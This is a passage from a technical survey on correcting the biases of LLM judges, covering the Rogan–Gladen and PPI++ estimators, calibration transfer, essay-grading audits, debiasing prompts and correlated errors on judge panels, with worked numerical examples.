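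Even a judge with low error rates can give an imprecise corrected share when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 61/70 = 0.871 and its specificity 91/94 = 0.968, so J was 0.84. The judge then classified 65,704 pairs. If it called 5% of a large group similar, most of those pairs would be false positives, and the corrected share would be 2.2%. The specificity estimate is based on three errors in 94 pairs, and its uncertainty alone would add a standard uncertainty of 2.1 percentage points to the corrected share. The paper includes this uncertainty in its intervals by resampling the error rates 10,000 times, and it sets negative estimates to zero.

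Setting negative estimates to zero avoids reporting an impossible number, but it adds no information and raises the average of many such estimates. A wide interval that includes zero describes the situation better.

### Answers that differ from the calibration set

PPI++ gets its precision by assuming that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source. Suppose instead that the user takes the 200 labels from a model with a true share of 0.70 and reuses them to correct the score of a model with a true share of 0.30. The judge accepts 48% of the new model's answers.

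| Method | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.30 | 0 |
| PPI | 0.48 − 0.02 = 0.46 | +0.16 |
| PPI++ | 0.70 + 0.52 × (0.48 − 0.72) = 0.575 | +0.275 |
| Human labels alone | 0.70 | +0.40 |

The judge overrated the old answers by two points, so PPI subtracts two points, but the judge overrates the new answers by 18. PPI++ does worse because it relies more on the old labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is still correct because the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

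Lee and colleagues find that the share of correct answers may differ between the calibration set and the new answers, as long as the probability of each verdict, given the true label, is the same in both. They confirmed this in a simulation where the true share was 0.5 in the test set and between 0.25 and 0.75 in the calibration set. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased whenever the two shares differed.

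The condition is easy to break. If a judge accepts long wrong answers more often than short ones, its specificity falls when an evaluated model writes longer answers. Error rates can also differ between evaluated models for unmeasured reasons, and later evidence shows that this can make a shared calibration fail. A user who corrects the total error without knowing its causes doesn't know which changes to look out for. A partial remedy is to estimate the error rates separately for short and long answers, correct each group, and combine the results. Each group then needs enough labels of both kinds. Lee and colleagues suggest this approach as future work, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) has a version for groups of outputs in a method that fits the judge's error rates by maximum likelihood.

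PPI++ is the better choice when the user has labels on a random sample of the answers to be scored. Rogan–Gladen is useful mainly when the labels come from elsewhere, and only if J is high and there is some evidence that the error rates carry over to the answers being scored.

### From two labels to a scale

With more than two grades, the two error rates become a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often the judge gives each grade to answers that deserve another. Inverting this matrix corrects the shares of all the grades at once. The number of error rates grows from 2 for a yes-or-no verdict to 30 for six grades.

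Lee and colleagues simulated this for 1,000 papers with six possible recommendations, a judge that avoided extreme grades, and 200 calibration items. The uncorrected judge gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced this to 265. The judge gave "weak reject" to 322 papers on average when the true number was 300, and the correction reduced this to 280. These averages come from only ten runs, and the correction made the results for both grades more than three times as variable. The researchers recommend merging rare grades or restricting which errors the table allows.

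For scores on a long scale, it is more practical to estimate a curve that converts the judge's score into a human score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested several such conversions in a large audit of essay grading. Sunkavalli preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

The audit covered 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English essays from a public collection called ASAP. Twelve judges from four model families scored each ENEM essay three times. ENEM scores run from 0 to 1,000 and are the sum of five marks for separate skills. The table shows six of the judges.

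| Judge | Mean difference from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and most severe judges differ by 219 points, but all twelve judges' correlations with human scores lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, so it stays the same if a judge takes 100 points off every essay. People who choose a judge by its correlation therefore learn nothing about its severity. They may also miss a change in severity between versions, such as the 133-point difference between the two Sonnet models.

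Two trained people scored each English essay, and their averages differed by at most 1% of the score range. The judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%. The human scores for ENEM are less reliable evidence because they come from websites where students submit practice essays, with one set of marks per essay and no record of who gave them. An error in the human average would shift all twelve differences by the same amount but leave their 219-point spread unchanged.

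### Offsets, lines and percentiles

After the preregistered analyses, Sunkavalli ran an exploratory test of three ways to convert judges' scores. Each conversion used 100 human-scored essays for calibration and 400 others for testing, repeated over 200 random splits.

- A *mean offset* adds the same number of points to every score, so that the judge's average matches the human average.
- A *linear map* also stretches or compresses the scale.
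- *Equipercentile mapping* matches ranks. A score at the judge's 20th percentile becomes the human score at the 20th percentile.

The error in the table is the root mean square, in points, averaged over the judges.

| Conversion | Error on new essays |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Mean offset | 160 |
| Linear map | 154 |
| Equipercentile mapping | 178 |

The difference between the offset and the linear map is too small to show which is better. A few labels are enough for most of the improvement, since the offset reduced the error to 167 points with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. After the correction, scores for individual essays still differ from the human scores by about 160 points. An offset estimated from 10 essays is therefore uncertain by 160/√10, or about 51 points, which gives an expected total error of √(160² + 51²), or about 168. More calibration essays can reduce the 51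 points but not the 160.

An error of 160 is still large. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180. The uncorrected judges did worse than that, and the corrected ones do only moderately better. Some of the remaining error comes from the human scores, but measuring how much would require a second human score for each ENEM essay.

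Equipercentile mapping may do poorly because it gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores, and not because of overfitting, which is Sunkavalli's explanation. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 180 and their correlation is 0.515 (the judges' average), the expected error is 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or about 177. The measured error is 178, so more calibration essays would probably not help much. The best straight line has an expected error of 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or 154, which also matches the measured result.

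The straight line achieves this by pulling uncertain scores towards the average, which is sensible for individual essays but misleading for comparing groups. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human scores, and a new class writes essays that are truly 100 points better than the calibration essays, the line will raise the class average by only about 25 points. This assumes the judge responds to quality in the same way for both groups. PPI++ had the same problem in the example with true shares of 0.70 and 0.30. The remedy in both cases is to take the calibration essays from the group being scored.

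### Passing and failing

The effect of a correction is easier to see when scores decide who passes. Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 on the ENEM scale to scores from Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges. Before correction, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the judge's. Correcting by a mean offset estimated from 100 essays cut this to 10%, but false passes, where only the judge's score passed, rose from 1% to 16%. The judge therefore still misclassified 26% of the essays. The linear map gave the same rates of false fails and false passes.

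The offset did more to balance the errors than to reduce their number. Almost every mistake had hurt a student before the correction, and the mistakes were divided more evenly afterwards. In an estimate of the share of students who pass, errors in opposite directions largely cancel, and the corrected figure is only 6 percentage points too high. But each misjudged student still gets the wrong result, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after calibration.

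### Severity that depends on quality

A single offset assumes that the judge is equally severe with weak and strong essays. Suppose a judge compresses the scale as follows.

| Human score | Judge's score | Judge's score plus 60 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 340 | 400 | +100 |
| 500 | 440 | 500 | 0 |
| 700 | 540 | 600 | −100 |

The judge scores essays 60 points too low on average. Adding 60 to every score corrects the average but leaves weak essays 100 points too high and strong ones 100 points too low. A linear map that subtracts 440 from each score, doubles the result and adds 500 would correct all three scores.

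The judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human score on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. This looks like strong compression, but Sunkavalli warns that *regression to the mean* exaggerates the pattern. Human scores contain random errors, so the essays with the lowest human scores include some that deserved more. A perfect judge would score those essays higher than the marker did, and would therefore appear lenient with weak writers and, for the same reason, severe with strong ones.

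The English essays allow a better test because each has two human scores. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first person's score and compared the judges' scores with the second person's. An error in the first score then affects which group an essay is in, but not the score the judges are compared with. On two of the four sets of essays, all eleven judges still compressed the scale. The effect was absent on another set and reversed on the last, which consists of long narratives.

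Compression therefore occurs on some tasks, but the ENEM figures are an upper limit on its size. Users need to test for it on their own material, ideally with two independent human scores for some of the items. Where it occurs, correcting with a single offset favours weak writers over strong ones. When the scores are for models, the gap between the worst and the best would look smaller than it is.

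### How flexible should the conversion be?

If a straight line is better than an offset, a curve might be better still. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a line with a neural network that can learn any smooth curve. The line is:

corrected score = α + β · judge's score

Morandi fits the correction by Bayesian regression, which also gives an interval for each corrected score. With 100 calibration items, α was 1.10 and β was 0.86, so a judge's score of 3 on a five-point scale became 1.10 + 0.86 × 3 = 3.68.

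Morandi separates three aims of a conversion: getting the average right, getting individual scores right, and reproducing the distribution of scores. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. Replacing every score with the human average gets the average exactly right but is useless for the other two aims. Equipercentile mapping reproduces the distribution but, as the essays showed, can be inaccurate for individual items.

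The test used 1,700 answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, with 200 held out. Distribution mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Conversion | Calibration items | Error of the average | Mean error per item | Distribution mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
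| Neural network | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

The line stopped improving after 100 items because it has only two coefficients and a term for scatter, while the network continued to improve with more items. Morandi recommends the line for about 100 calibration items and the network for 1,000 or more.

The evidence for that rule is weak. The judge was a formula, not a language model, and it distorted reference scores that came from GPT-4 instead of people. Morandi included a curved term in the formula that no straight line can fit, so the network's advantage with 1,500 items was built into the test. The line's advantage with 100 items is doubtful too. When Morandi repeated the experiment with 50 random draws, the line's average distribution mismatch was 0.060, about the same as the network's 0.058 from a single draw.

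Even in these favourable conditions, fifteen times as many labels and a neural network reduced the error per item only from 0.356 to 0.320. The synthetic judge also had a correlation of about 0.9 with the reference, compared with 0.5 for the essay judges. With real judges, scatter is likely to hide much of the curve that a flexible method could learn. Morandi suggests starting with the line and checking β. If β is probably below about 0.3, the judge's scores are too weakly related to the human scores for any conversion to help, and the user should look at the judge's prompt instead.

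## Changing the judge instead of correcting its scores

Rewriting a judge's prompt or training the judge further adjusts the judge instead of correcting its scores, so earlier estimates of its errors no longer apply. The same is true of giving the judge a scoring rubric, asking it to reason before it answers, or adding more judges.

Adjusting the judge can improve individual verdicts, which correcting the average cannot do. But it can also change errors that the user wasn't trying to fix.

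### Five judges and four ways to change them

Soumik compared a plain prompt with several debiasing strategies, using the same five judges as in his bias measurements. These are the four main strategies.

- *Swapping* runs the plain prompt in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ.
- *Rubric* asks the judge to score each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The judge then gives its verdict separately.
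- *Reasoning* asks for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.
- *Combined* puts the rubric and the reasoning into one prompt, and runs it in both orders with the same tie rule.

The table shows how often each judge's verdict (A, B or tie) matched the human verdict on 400 MT-Bench pairs, in percent.

| Judge | Plain | Swapping | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
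| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

The combined strategy raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude, 7.5 for Flash and 4.5 for Llama, but only the gains for Claude and Flash remained significant after allowing for the number of tests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant change, although a test on 400 pairs can reliably detect only changes of about four or five points or more. Flash cost about a fifteenth as much per comparison as Claude and agreed with people at least as often.

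The combined strategy hardly changed GPT-4o's agreement, but it corrected 42 wrong verdicts and made 39 right ones wrong, so at least a fifth of the 400 verdicts changed. The number of ties rose from 14 to 83. A user who kept the old error rates because agreement was about the same would be correcting for the wrong errors.

### Side effects on other biases

Soumik also repeated his bias tests with the new prompts. The next table shows how the combined strategy affected each judge. A positive length bias means the judge prefers the padded answer.

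| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Agreement, LLMBar | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +11.5 | +4.0 | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +7.5 | +1.0 | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.5 | −13.0 | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.7 | −8.1 | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.5 | −7.0 | +0.40 → +0.32 |

Four of the five judges shifted towards longer answers. The rubric's score for completeness might encourage this, but it can't be the only cause, because reasoning without a rubric had already moved GPT-4o to +0.26. With 50 pairs per judge, any one of these shifts could be due to chance. No strategy reduced length bias in all five judges.

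Reasoning alone reduced style bias in some judges, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the combined strategy, style bias was 0.73 and 0.74 respectively, so the improvement disappeared. This is some evidence that reducing one kind of error can raise another, but the pattern differs between judges, and Soumik describes these interactions as smaller and less consistent than his first analysis suggested.

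The tie rule probably caused the losses on LLMBar, because it also lowered every judge's agreement there when used with the plain prompt. Reasoning alone did not lower any judge's agreement on LLMBar, and it raised Claude's by 13 points.

### Why agreement can rise while a bias stays

The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points but did not reduce its style bias. This can happen because errors of every kind lower agreement. Suppose 40 of a judge's 100 verdicts are wrong, 10 of them because of formatting. If a new prompt fixes 12 of the other 30, agreement rises from 60% to 72%, but formatting still causes 10 errors, which are now 36% of all errors instead of 25%.

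Some of Claude's gain may also come from declaring fewer ties. With the plain prompt, it declared 98 ties in a single order, close to the human reference's 97 but evidently often on different pairs. When it reasoned first, it declared only 14. A judge that picks a winner more often can agree with people more often even if its bias toward markdown is unchanged.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, also found that judges with similar accuracy can differ in bias. They took pairs of answers that people had ranked and made the worse answer more appealing in an irrelevant way, such as by lengthening it or giving it a confident tone. For some biases, they instead changed the prompt or the order of the answers, or added a gender or race cue to the better answer. Their bias sensitivity rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after these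 changes. Two scoring models built on Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy on the original pairs, 83.1% and 83.0%, but their bias sensitivity rates were 23.3% and 11.4%.

To find out whether a particular bias has gone, the user has to measure that bias again with the new judge.

### A second model that looks for bias

A user can train a model to catch biased verdicts, rather than change the prompt. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), built a detector that works alongside the judge.

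1. The judge gives a verdict.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, and writes an analysis that ends with "biased" or "not biased".
3. If the detector reports a bias, the judge sees the analysis and decides again.
4. The cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a fixed limit.

The judge's parameters stay the same, so this also works with commercial models that users cannot train. But the verdicts now come from two models together, so the pair needs calibrating as one instrument.

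The training data covered four biases: length, position, emotional tone, and *bandwagon bias* (a preference for whatever the prompt describes as the majority's choice). The length examples paired a correct answer to a mathematics problem, cut to its final number (about two tokens), with a wrong worked solution of about 139 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter detector raised the average accuracy of eight judges on these pairs by 37.2 points. The smallest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 20.2% to 92.0%.

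A detector could achieve this by learning that the shorter answer is always right. Yang, Bao and colleagues checked for this shortcut with pairs where the longer answer was always correct. A version trained only on the labels "biased" and "not biased" scored zero on these pairs, while the version trained to write out its reasoning still worked.

The gains were much smaller on other benchmarks. In the length-bias tests on LLMBar, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1%, and a 14-billion-parameter version raised it to 79.2%. On JudgeBench, average accuracy was 70.5% without a detector, 72.6% with the smaller one and 77.3% with the larger. The smaller detector made some judges less accurate, including Llama 3.1 405B, which fell from 80.7% to 74.1% on JudgeBench.

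These tests used new questions but covered only length and bandwagon bias, both of which were in the training data. They provide no evidence that the detector would catch a bias it had not been trained on, such as self-preference.

### Training the judge on biased examples

Zhou and colleagues trained the judge itself. They used GPT-4o to write extra wrong answers with the attractive features that tend to mislead judges, and used reinforcement learning to reward the judge for choosing the right answer. The training covered 12 biases, including length, formatting, position, flattery and cues to the writer's gender or race.

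Training with biased examples reduced the bias sensitivity rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without those examples reduced it to 20.7%, so about six of the 16 points came from ordinary training in judging. Compared with ordinary training, the biased examples also lowered accuracy on four general benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.7 points. Adding more biased examples mostly lowered accuracy further, without reducing the bias sensitivity rate below 10.8%.

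One result suggests that the training may have overcorrected. The trained judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs but on 77.4% of the pairs with a biasing distraction added, even though a distraction should not make a pair easier to judge. In most of the test, the distraction favoured the worse answer, so a judge that had learned to mark down long or confident answers would do better with it than without it. The bias sensitivity rate does not measure this effect because it counts only verdicts that go from right to wrong. The reported figures imply that roughly 8% of all verdicts did so after training, while about 13% went from wrong to right.

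A test for overcorrection would need examples in which the same features appear on the better answer as often as on the worse one. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) applies this idea to training, using balanced examples in which the biasing cue doesn't help predict the reward.

Zhou and colleagues tested on new material, using pairs from a different dataset that a different model had rewritten, but all 12 biases appeared in both the training and test pairs. Neither of the two trained remedies therefore has a published result for a bias left out of training. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned on debiasing data learned surface patterns that carried over poorly to other biases. Until someone tests this, the safer assumption is that training a judge reduces only the biases included in its training.

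### Panels and the errors that judges share

Another common adjustment is to replace one judge with several and take the average or the majority verdict. Suppose nine judges all overstate a model's win rate by 5 points for the same reason, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 points. For the panel's average, this gives:

Independent errors: 6 / √9 = 2 points

Shared error: (9 × 5) / 9 = 5 points

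The panel has removed two thirds of the scatter and none of the shared bias.

Whether a panel helps depends on the bias. The length biases of Soumik's five judges have different signs, so they partly cancel and average 0.18. The same judges' style biases are all positive and average 0.53. A panel drawn from several model families also dilutes, but does not remove, each judge's preference for its own family.

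Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far judges' errors overlap. Nine judges from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference was the majority verdict of 100 people on each pair. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about this many independent ones:

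effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items. Nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors should have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when chance would produce fewer than one. About half of these shared mistakes were verdicts of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the items had that label. Majority voting preserves this shared bias toward "contradiction". More elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

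The best single judge, Qwen3 32B, scored 71.8%. This comparison slightly understates the panel's benefit, because Kohli needed the human labels to identify the best judge. The average judge scored about 67.5%, so someone without labels would have gained about 4.5 points on average by using the panel instead of picking one judge.

Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right on 91% to 93% of them, but the error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing leading judges from different companies did not help much, since their average error correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models.

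Adding weaker judges makes a panel's errors more independent but does not necessarily improve its verdicts. A mixed panel of six leading and five small open-weight judges had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority verdict was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number describes the loss of independent information and does not predict a panel's accuracy.

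How the votes are counted does affect the stated uncertainty. When ten judges vote on 100 pairs, the result should be treated as 100 observations rather than 1,000, because votes on the same pair are not independent. In one set of resampled comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference 79% of the time when they treated every vote as a separate observation, but only 52% of the time when they counted each pair once. Even when each pair is counted once, the stated uncertainty leaves out any bias that the whole panel shares.

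### When to adjust

Adjusting the judge makes most sense when its bias is large and the user controls it. A large bias usually means many wrong verdicts, and correcting the average doesn't fix them. Reducing the judge's errors also makes the later correction more precise. The judge in the previous section had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and PPI++ gave an interval of ±0.053 with 200 human labels. If a better prompt raised the specificity to 0.9, the same number of labels would give ±0.045.

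When a bias is small and stable, correcting the scores is usually better than changing the judge, because a new prompt may change the judge's other errors and the user has to calibrate again anyway. A user who has to compare new scores with old ones also has a reason to keep the same judge, unless the old answers are still available for the new judge to score. In a public benchmark with a fixed judge and prompt, correction may be the only option.

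After adjusting the judge, the user should keep the new prompt, model and settings fixed, then calibrate it as a new judge. This takes less work than the first calibration because the human labels describe the answers, not the judge, so they remain valid. The user only has to collect the new judge's verdicts on those answers.

The labels used to choose a prompt should not also be used to estimate its remaining error. Suppose a user tries ten prompts on 200 labelled answers, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will appear to be about 75% accurate by luck alone. The user can avoid mistaking that luck for an improvement by setting aside some labels to test the final prompt.

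## Testing whether a correction holds for other tasks, prompts and evaluated models

A judge saves the most work when the user can label one set of answers, estimate the judge's error rates from it, and reuse those rates for a new evaluated model, a new task or a reworded prompt. This only works if the error rates stay the same in the new conditions, so the user has to check whether they do.

### Two equally good models

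Suppose models A and B both answer 70% of questions correctly, but the judge makes more mistakes on B's answers, perhaps because B's explanations are harder to follow.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Share the judge accepts | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 0.70 | 0.70 |
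| Corrected with A's rates | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The raw scores show a false gap of 4 points. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens it to nearly 7. To see why, subtract one Rogan–Gladen estimate from the other, with the same rates in both:

(p_A + q0 − 1)/J − (p_B + q0 − 1)/J = (p_A − p_B)/J

Here J is 0.6, so the gap becomes 0.04/0.6 = 0.067. Dividing by J restores a real gap that the judge has shrunk, but it also enlarges a false gap by the same factor.

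Changing the estimator doesn't help, because any unbiased correction based on one model's labels has to divide the judge's gap by J, as James Fiedler proves in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. PPI++ can normally give a weak judge little weight, but if the labels come only from another model, the weight has to be 1/J, and PPI++ is then equivalent to Rogan–Gladen.

Fiedler also derives the error in B's corrected score. If Δq1 and Δq0 are B's sensitivity and specificity minus A's, θ is B's true share and J is A's, then:

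error = [θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J

In the example this is (−0.07 + 0.03)/0.6 = −0.067. The two terms partly cancel because both rates fell.

With 5,000 questions per model and 200 labelled answers from A, the corrected gap would be 6.7 ± 3.3 points (treating the verdicts on the two models as independent). This interval excludes the true value of zero because it accounts for how precisely the labels determine A's error rates, but not for the possibility that those rates are wrong for B.

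The same mismatch does much less harm when the models' true shares are far apart. If B's true share were 40%, the judge would accept 56% of its answers. The raw gap would be 16 points and the corrected gap 27, much closer to the true gap of 30. Shared calibration is riskiest when two models are nearly equal, because most of the raw gap can then be error.

### Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 in four subjects

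Fiedler tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key provides the reference values. Fiedler chose to evaluate Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B because they perform about equally well. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. One third of the questions were used for calibration and the rest for testing.

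For shared calibration, Fiedler used labels on Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one. For PPI++, he used labels on both models' answers to half as many questions, which kept the total number of labels the same. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Subject | Judge | True gap | Raw gap | Shared calibration | PPI++ |
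|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
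| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 (−17.7 to +1.1) | +1.0 (−7.6 to +9.6) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 (−4.6 to +10.8) | +5.5 (−3.9 to +14.8) |

In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. In Mistral's raw scores, it was 12.7 points behind, and dividing by Mistral's J on Qwen's answers, 0.38, increased this gap to 33 points. Both biology intervals for shared calibration lie entirely below zero, so a reader would confidently conclude that Gemma was the worse model.

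In all eight rows, shared calibration took the gap further from the truth than the raw scores did, though these are near ties, the hardest case for this method. It did better on one individual score, Gemma's in law. Mistral accepted 72% of Gemma's answers when only 33% were correct, and correction with Qwen's rates gave 35%. That estimate was close partly by luck, since its interval ran from 0 to 65%. In mathematics and biology, where the raw scores were at most 10 points off, the same correction moved Gemma's score further from the truth.

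The law results also show that the gap between two models' scores can be right when both scores are badly wrong. Mistral accepted more than twice as many answers as it should have, overrating each model by 39 points. The errors cancelled, so the raw gap was almost exact, and someone who checked only the gap would have missed them.

Giving each model its own Rogan–Gladen correction removed the confident wrong answers in biology but left intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ did much better, with intervals 14 to 19 points wide that contained the true gap in seven of the eight rows, but they were usually still too wide to show which model was ahead.

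In biology, PPI++ got the sign right but overshot by about 9 points, and with twice as many labels the intervals for both judges excluded the true gap. The calibration questions may have happened to suit Gemma better than the test questions did, which is a more likely main cause than the judges. If so, the labels alone would have given much the same result. The judges gave so little information about Gemma's answers that the best weight λ for Gemma is at most about 0.1, so PPI++ relied almost entirely on the labels. Both judges also led to nearly the same overshoot.

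Part of the judges' error may arise because the answer key records whether the final option was correct, while the judges assessed the reasoning. A model that guesses correctly after a muddled argument gets credit from the key but not from a careful judge. If Gemma did this more often than Qwen, the judges' sensitivity would be lower for Gemma. In biology, sensitivity was 75% for Gemma and at least 98% for Qwen. Favouritism towards its own model family cannot explain why Gemma 4 31B rejected so many of Gemma 3's correct answers.

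### Equal J with different error rates

Fiedler proposes checking two quantities before relying on a corrected comparison between two models. One is J for each model, because a low J makes corrected scores unstable. The other is ΔJ, the difference between the two models' values of J, with its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against shared calibration, but an interval that includes zero does not establish that shared calibration is safe.

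In simulations, the true gap between the models was 5 points, and sensitivity equalled specificity for each model. When J was 0.05 higher for one model than for the other (ΔJ = 0.05), the intervals from shared calibration contained the true gap too rarely even at moderate values of J, and coverage worsened as J fell. With J fixed at 0.3 for one model, raising ΔJ to 0.3 made shared calibration worse than no correction in both bias and coverage. PPI++ with labels from each model stayed close to the intended 95% coverage throughout.

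In these simulations sensitivity and specificity always rise together. If the judge is instead stricter with one model, sensitivity falls while specificity rises, and J may not change. Suppose the judge in the opening example has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 on model B. J is then 0.6 for both models, so ΔJ is zero. But the judge accepts only 62% of B's answers, and correcting this figure with A's rates gives 53%. Two equally good models now appear 17 points apart. This error is far larger than before, and ΔJ does not detect it.

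Something similar happened on MMLU-Pro. The table shows the judges' rates on Gemma's answers minus their rates on Qwen's.

| Subject | Judge | ΔJ (95% interval) | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | −0.12 (−0.25 to +0.02) | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 (−0.14 to +0.08) | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | −0.24 | −0.05 |
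| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | −0.10 (−0.25 to +0.04) | +0.06 | −0.16 |

ΔJ clearly indicates a problem in biology but not in engineering, where Mistral was more lenient with Gemma and shared calibration was almost 20 points off. The drop in specificity from 80% to 64% was statistically clear when tested alone. With these rates, the error formula gives an overestimate of 12 to 36 points, whatever Gemma's true accuracy.

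The same formula accounts for most of the failure in mathematics. It predicts that correcting with Qwen's rates would lower Gemma's score by about 5 points with either judge, even though the ΔJ intervals include zero and look acceptable. The change in sensitivity was statistically clear with Mistral as the judge, but neither sensitivity nor specificity changed clearly with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, so checking the two rates separately could have missed that case too.

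Fiedler's reporting checklist includes sensitivity and specificity as well as J, and these cases are a good reason to examine the two rates separately. Users can also put the estimated rates into the error formula, which combines them according to how they affect the score.

Either check requires labels on the new model's answers, so the first use of a shared calibration saves little labeling. With 200 labels on each model and error rates like those in the example, the interval for ΔJ would be about ±0.18. Fiedler suggests that once the error rates prove stable for a set of models, later evaluations of those models don't need new labels.

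### From mathematics to law, and from preferences to correctness

Fiedler did not test whether a correction transfers between tasks, but his figures also make that possible. For example, a user could estimate Mistral's error rates in judging Qwen's mathematics answers, then apply them to Qwen's answers in biology and law.

| Subject | True accuracy | Raw score | Corrected with the mathematics rates |
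|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 72% | 83% | 77% |
| Law | 31% | 70% | 52% |

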